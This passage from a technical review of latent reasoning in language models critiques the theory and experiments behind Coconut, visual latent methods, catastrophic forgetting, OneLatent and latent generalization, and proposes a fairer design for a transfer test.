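For four valid steps with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, D is 0.05. With 0.97 on one step and 0.01 on each of the others, it is 2.08. The paper proves that D grows without limit as a written chain becomes more certain, and that it stays finite for Coconut. (The theorem linking D to the index contains an error. For ten options and an index of 0.5 it gives a minimum of 0.51, but D is 0.37 when the other nine options are equally likely. A corrected formula still rises with the index.)

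According to the final theorems, a model that learns from its own poor latent states stays worse than an ideal model however much data it is trained on, but with the curriculum the gap closes as the data grow. The paper concludes that latent reasoning needs a curriculum. Cheng and Zhang's small networks are a counterexample, since they learned to search from answers alone. The theorem on poor latent states also assumes that the model imitates those states, whereas Coconut without the curriculum is trained on the answer.

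### The assumption to attack

The first assumption to question is that written reasoning is always nearly certain of its next step. The paper calls this inherent to training on fixed solutions and models it with a probability distribution that puts almost all the weight on one option. It then proves that such a distribution is far from uniform, which nearly restates the assumption.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the training data. If half the solutions to the runner's problem start with 180 and half with 9, the training loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and repeated sampling will then produce both. The paper's response is that each chain must still commit to its steps to calculate correctly. But a single written chain can list several branches before choosing one.

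Without this assumption, the two designs differ little. The guarantee for Coconut depends on showing that no token receives a probability of exactly 1. Softmax never gives a probability of 1 when all the scores are finite, so a written-chain model with bounded hidden states has the same guarantee. The proof also covers only the curriculum stages where some written steps remain, not the last stage, which has none.

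A low index is also only weakly linked to bad arithmetic, because the formula gives only the smallest possible gap. If a thought gives one token a probability of 0.6 and 400 others 0.001 each, the gap is log 600 ≈ 6.4, well above the 4.6 that an index of 0.99 guarantees.

The proof for search also assumes that latent states settle at a fixed point or stay within a bounded region, and the paper supports this with plots in which successive states move closer together. This assumption partly works against the theory, because a step that pulls different states together also shrinks errors and keeps them from building up without limit.

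The paper's experiments used GPT-2 with six latent thoughts and one random seed. The researchers plotted the Symbolic Index for one problem from each dataset, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for the GSM8K problem and below 0.6 for the ProsQA problem. As they added more noise, Coconut's accuracy fell steadily, while that of written reasoning changed little at first and then dropped sharply. But they disturbed every latent thought in Coconut, and disturbed the written chain only just before the model chose each token. Choosing a token removes small errors, so a fairer test would also disturb the vectors that later positions attend to.

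The same noise did less damage on ProsQA than on GSM8K, as the theory predicts. There are two simpler explanations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that pretrained Coconut models rarely needed their latent thoughts on ProsQA. ProsQA questions also have only two options, so a model that guesses is right half the time.

Later results suggest that the arithmetic deficit is not inevitable. GPT-2 did slightly better on arithmetic with SIM-CoT's step targets than with written steps. Exact values still seem to be a weak point, since *Selective Latent Thinking* avoided most of its losses by leaving numbers in text. The theory therefore describes a plausible tendency of Coconut's training more than a limit on latent reasoning. It is also not direct evidence about transfer, because the experiments trained and tested each model on the same kind of task.

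### From pictures to expert knowledge

Models that reason about images provide a more direct test of transfer. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, compared several latent methods built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They included MM-Vista, a test of mathematics in pictures, and MMMU, a set of university-level questions from many subjects. MMMU-Pro is a harder version that has up to ten answer options and leaves out questions a model can answer from the text alone. The unmodified model scored 58.7%, 52.5% and 37.5% on the three tests. The table gives each method's change in percentage points:

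| Method | Trains the weights | MM-Vista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Yes | +3.70 | +0.12 | −3.52 |
| CoVT | Yes | +5.60 | −2.13 | −3.35 |
| LVR | Yes | +2.70 | −0.24 | −2.65 |
| LVR with reinforcement learning | Yes | +3.90 | +1.06 | −1.56 |
| DMLR | No | +0.40 | +1.65 | −0.40 |
| The new method | No | +5.00 | +1.77 | +0.64 |

All four trained models improved on visual mathematics and got worse on MMMU-Pro. CoVT, which learns from outlines, depth maps and edges in images, had the largest gain on visual mathematics and nearly the largest loss on MMMU-Pro.

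Two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged did best on MMMU-Pro, which suggests that training damaged knowledge or skills the model already had. But ICoT, a prompting method that inserts pieces of the image into a written chain of reasoning, also involves no training, and it scored 5.37 points below the unmodified model. A poor prompting method can therefore lower scores as much as poor training.

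The latent thoughts probably did not cause LVR's losses. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, added noise to them or swapped them between questions, the accuracy of both LVR versions changed by at most one point on two other benchmarks. They argue that training on answers teaches such models a shortcut from the image to the answer. As evidence, they report that the untrained model's accuracy rose steadily when it was given latent thoughts from successive stages of training, while the trained model's own accuracy fluctuated.

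Their method avoids the problem by adjusting four latent vectors separately for each question. Five steps pull each vector towards image regions that the question attends to and push it away from irrelevant ones. Fifteen more steps try small random changes and favour those that make the model's word probabilities more concentrated from one vector to the next. With Eₖ for the entropy of the ten most likely tokens at vector k, the reward is

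R = (1/3) · Σₖ max(0, Eₖ − Eₖ₊₁)

For example, entropies of 2.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0 give a reward of (0.5 + 0 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.37. The reward is calculated without reference to the correct answers, so confident mistakes can score well. After the first five steps, the model scored 0.46 points below the unmodified one on MMMU-Pro. The remaining steps produced the overall gain.

That gain of 0.64 points is about 11 of 1,730 questions. Three runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but this measures only the randomness of the method, not the variation from which questions are in the test. For a single score near 38%, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 1.2 points, although comparing two methods on the same questions removes part of it. The result is also weak evidence of transfer, because the method learns nothing on one task that it could apply to another.

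### Loss of earlier abilities

In *catastrophic forgetting*, new training destroys an earlier ability. A simple measure is the drop in the model's score on tasks that the training did not cover. By this measure, LVR lost 2.65 points on MMMU-Pro.

*ONELATENT* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for latent training. OneLatent recommends items to users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. A large teacher model writes explanations of why a user might want an item, and a small model learns to produce them after three special tokens. The small model then learns to name the next item directly after the same tokens. The tokens are identical for every user, although the hidden states at their positions vary, so they are closer to learned placeholders than to Coconut's latent thoughts.

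On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the model with latent supervision scored higher in every category than a model trained to write its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues present this as a chart and conclude that latent supervision preserves general knowledge better. But comparing two trained models doesn't show how much knowledge either lost in training. Suppose the original model scored 50%, the latent one 45% and the written one 40%. Latent training would have preserved more, but still lowered the original score by a tenth. The two models also went through different training stages, all with the same seed, and the latent one learned to write explanations too, so the form of the reasoning is only one possible cause of the difference.

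Written reasoning was an unusually weak baseline in this study. On the company's own data, one trained model had the right item code among its top 64 predictions 18.5% of the time when it answered directly, but only 15.1% when it wrote its reasoning first. OneLatent reached 19.9%. When the researchers replaced its three special tokens with random ordinary ones, it still reached 19.4% to 19.5%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on the special tokens.

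Forgetting also affects models that reason in text, and the kind of training may matter more than whether the reasoning is written out. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Huan and colleagues (2025) of whether training on mathematics improves other abilities, for the point that supervised training and reinforcement learning can change a model's capabilities differently. One plausible reason is that supervised training raises the probability of a given solution even if the model would almost never have written it. A token with a probability of 0.01 causes a large weight update every time it appears in a worked solution. In reinforcement learning, the model produces that token in only about one attempt in a hundred, so training mostly adjusts what the model already does.

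The two versions of LVR fit this idea. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training recovered 1.1 of the 2.65 points lost on MMMU-Pro. This is only one pair of models, however, and the loss had already occurred in the supervised stage. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all begin with supervised training, so later reinforcement learning would have to reverse any forgetting that this training causes.

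### Facts stored in the weights

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) uses "latent" in a different sense, to describe knowledge that follows from facts stored in a model's weights but that the training text never stated. The model writes out its reasoning in full. The term comes from psychology, where latent learning means picking up information that becomes useful only later.

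The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about invented categories, with facts of the same form as "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded". They then asked the model for conclusions that combine two facts, such as "dogs are warm-blooded", or reverse one, such as "mammals include dogs". Some reversals, unlike the strict ones, could also be inferred from other facts.

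Chaudhry and colleagues tried two ways to improve the answers. The first was to add training data. They gave a model the whole dataset in its prompt, had it generate statements that follow from the facts, and trained on those as well. The second was to train the model to recall relevant facts in writing before answering, first on a handful of examples from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning on 974 questions. They also used reinforcement learning on the versions without written reasoning, so that reinforcement learning alone could not explain a difference.

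The transfer test used a second set of invented categories with new names and partly different properties. The model received the documents for this set, but no added statements and no reinforcement learning on it.

| Questions | Added training data | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Combining facts, first set | Worse than written reasoning | Close to having all the documents in the prompt |
| Combining facts, second set | No measurable gain over the documents alone | About as good as on the first set |
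| Strict reversals, first set | Some gain | Less effective than added data |
| Strict reversals, second set | The gain disappeared | Better than added data, far below having the documents in the prompt |

The added data had probably helped with strict reversals on the first set because they contained some of the test questions almost word for word. The model learned further facts from them, whereas with written reasoning it learned a procedure that also worked on facts it had never practised with. Reinforcement learning without written steps did not produce this transfer.

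Strict reversals remained hard because they offer no chain of facts to follow. In a related test with fictional celebrities, the model had learned only to go from names to descriptions, and had to find a name from a description. It sometimes succeeded by proposing names and recalling each person's description until one matched. Small errors in checking can ruin this strategy. If the model wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect names and must reject 60 before reaching the right one, it gets that far only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). Without written reasoning, the model did not improve even with 16 attempts.

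This is good evidence that a written skill can carry over to new facts, but not that it can transfer from facts to arithmetic, because both sets use the same kinds of question. The study did not test continuous-thought models. A hidden version of the procedure would have to retrieve a fact in one latent thought and use it in the next. Some small models learned to do this only when the training required it.

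### A fair transfer test

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. A better test would train several versions of one pretrained model on the same problems:

| Version | Between question and answer | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Whatever it normally does | Abilities it had before training |
| Answers only | Nothing | Exposure to the problems |
| Written steps | The worked solution | The benefit of the solutions |
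| Placeholders | Six identical vectors, introduced by the same curriculum | Extra computation and the curriculum |
| Latent thoughts | Six latent thoughts | The version under test |

Latent training needs several passes in sequence for each example, so versions trained on the same data may use different amounts of computation. The experimenter should therefore compare them once with the same number of examples and once with the same computing budget. Every version should also get the same number of trial runs to find good settings, and these runs must not use the transfer tasks. Nishat and colleagues tried 624 combinations of settings before their main experiments and found that learning was sensitive to them, so a method could do better just because it had more tuning.

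The results should show test-time accuracy against time taken, because a written chain of 25 tokens and six latent thoughts take different amounts of time. It would also help to compare versions at checkpoints where they are equally accurate on the training tasks, since a method that learned less would otherwise have less to transfer.

One run per version is not enough to compare two versions reliably. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points. With five seeds each, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of 4 points but not one of 1 point.

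The researchers should choose the transfer tasks before seeing any results. With eight independent tests and a 5% chance of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%, even if nothing transfers.

The tasks should also differ from the training problems by varying amounts. Nishat and colleagues did this with puzzles in which a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. They tested small language models on new examples of familiar rules, on familiar rules with a different grid size, and on puzzles from the original benchmark. Accuracy fell sharply outside the training conditions, even when only the grid size changed. For latent reasoning, the equivalent tests would range from new arithmetic problems to longer ones, then search puzzles and a general knowledge test. All versions should be given a few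 examples of the required answer format, so that errors caused by an unfamiliar format are not mistaken for failures of reasoning.

Another set of models should be trained on search and given the arithmetic tests. If the trade-off between search and arithmetic comes from the form of the steps, models that use latent thoughts should do relatively better on search, and models that write out their steps should do relatively better on arithmetic, whichever task they were trained on. If each model instead does best on the kind of task it was trained on, the choice of training task matters more than whether the steps are hidden.
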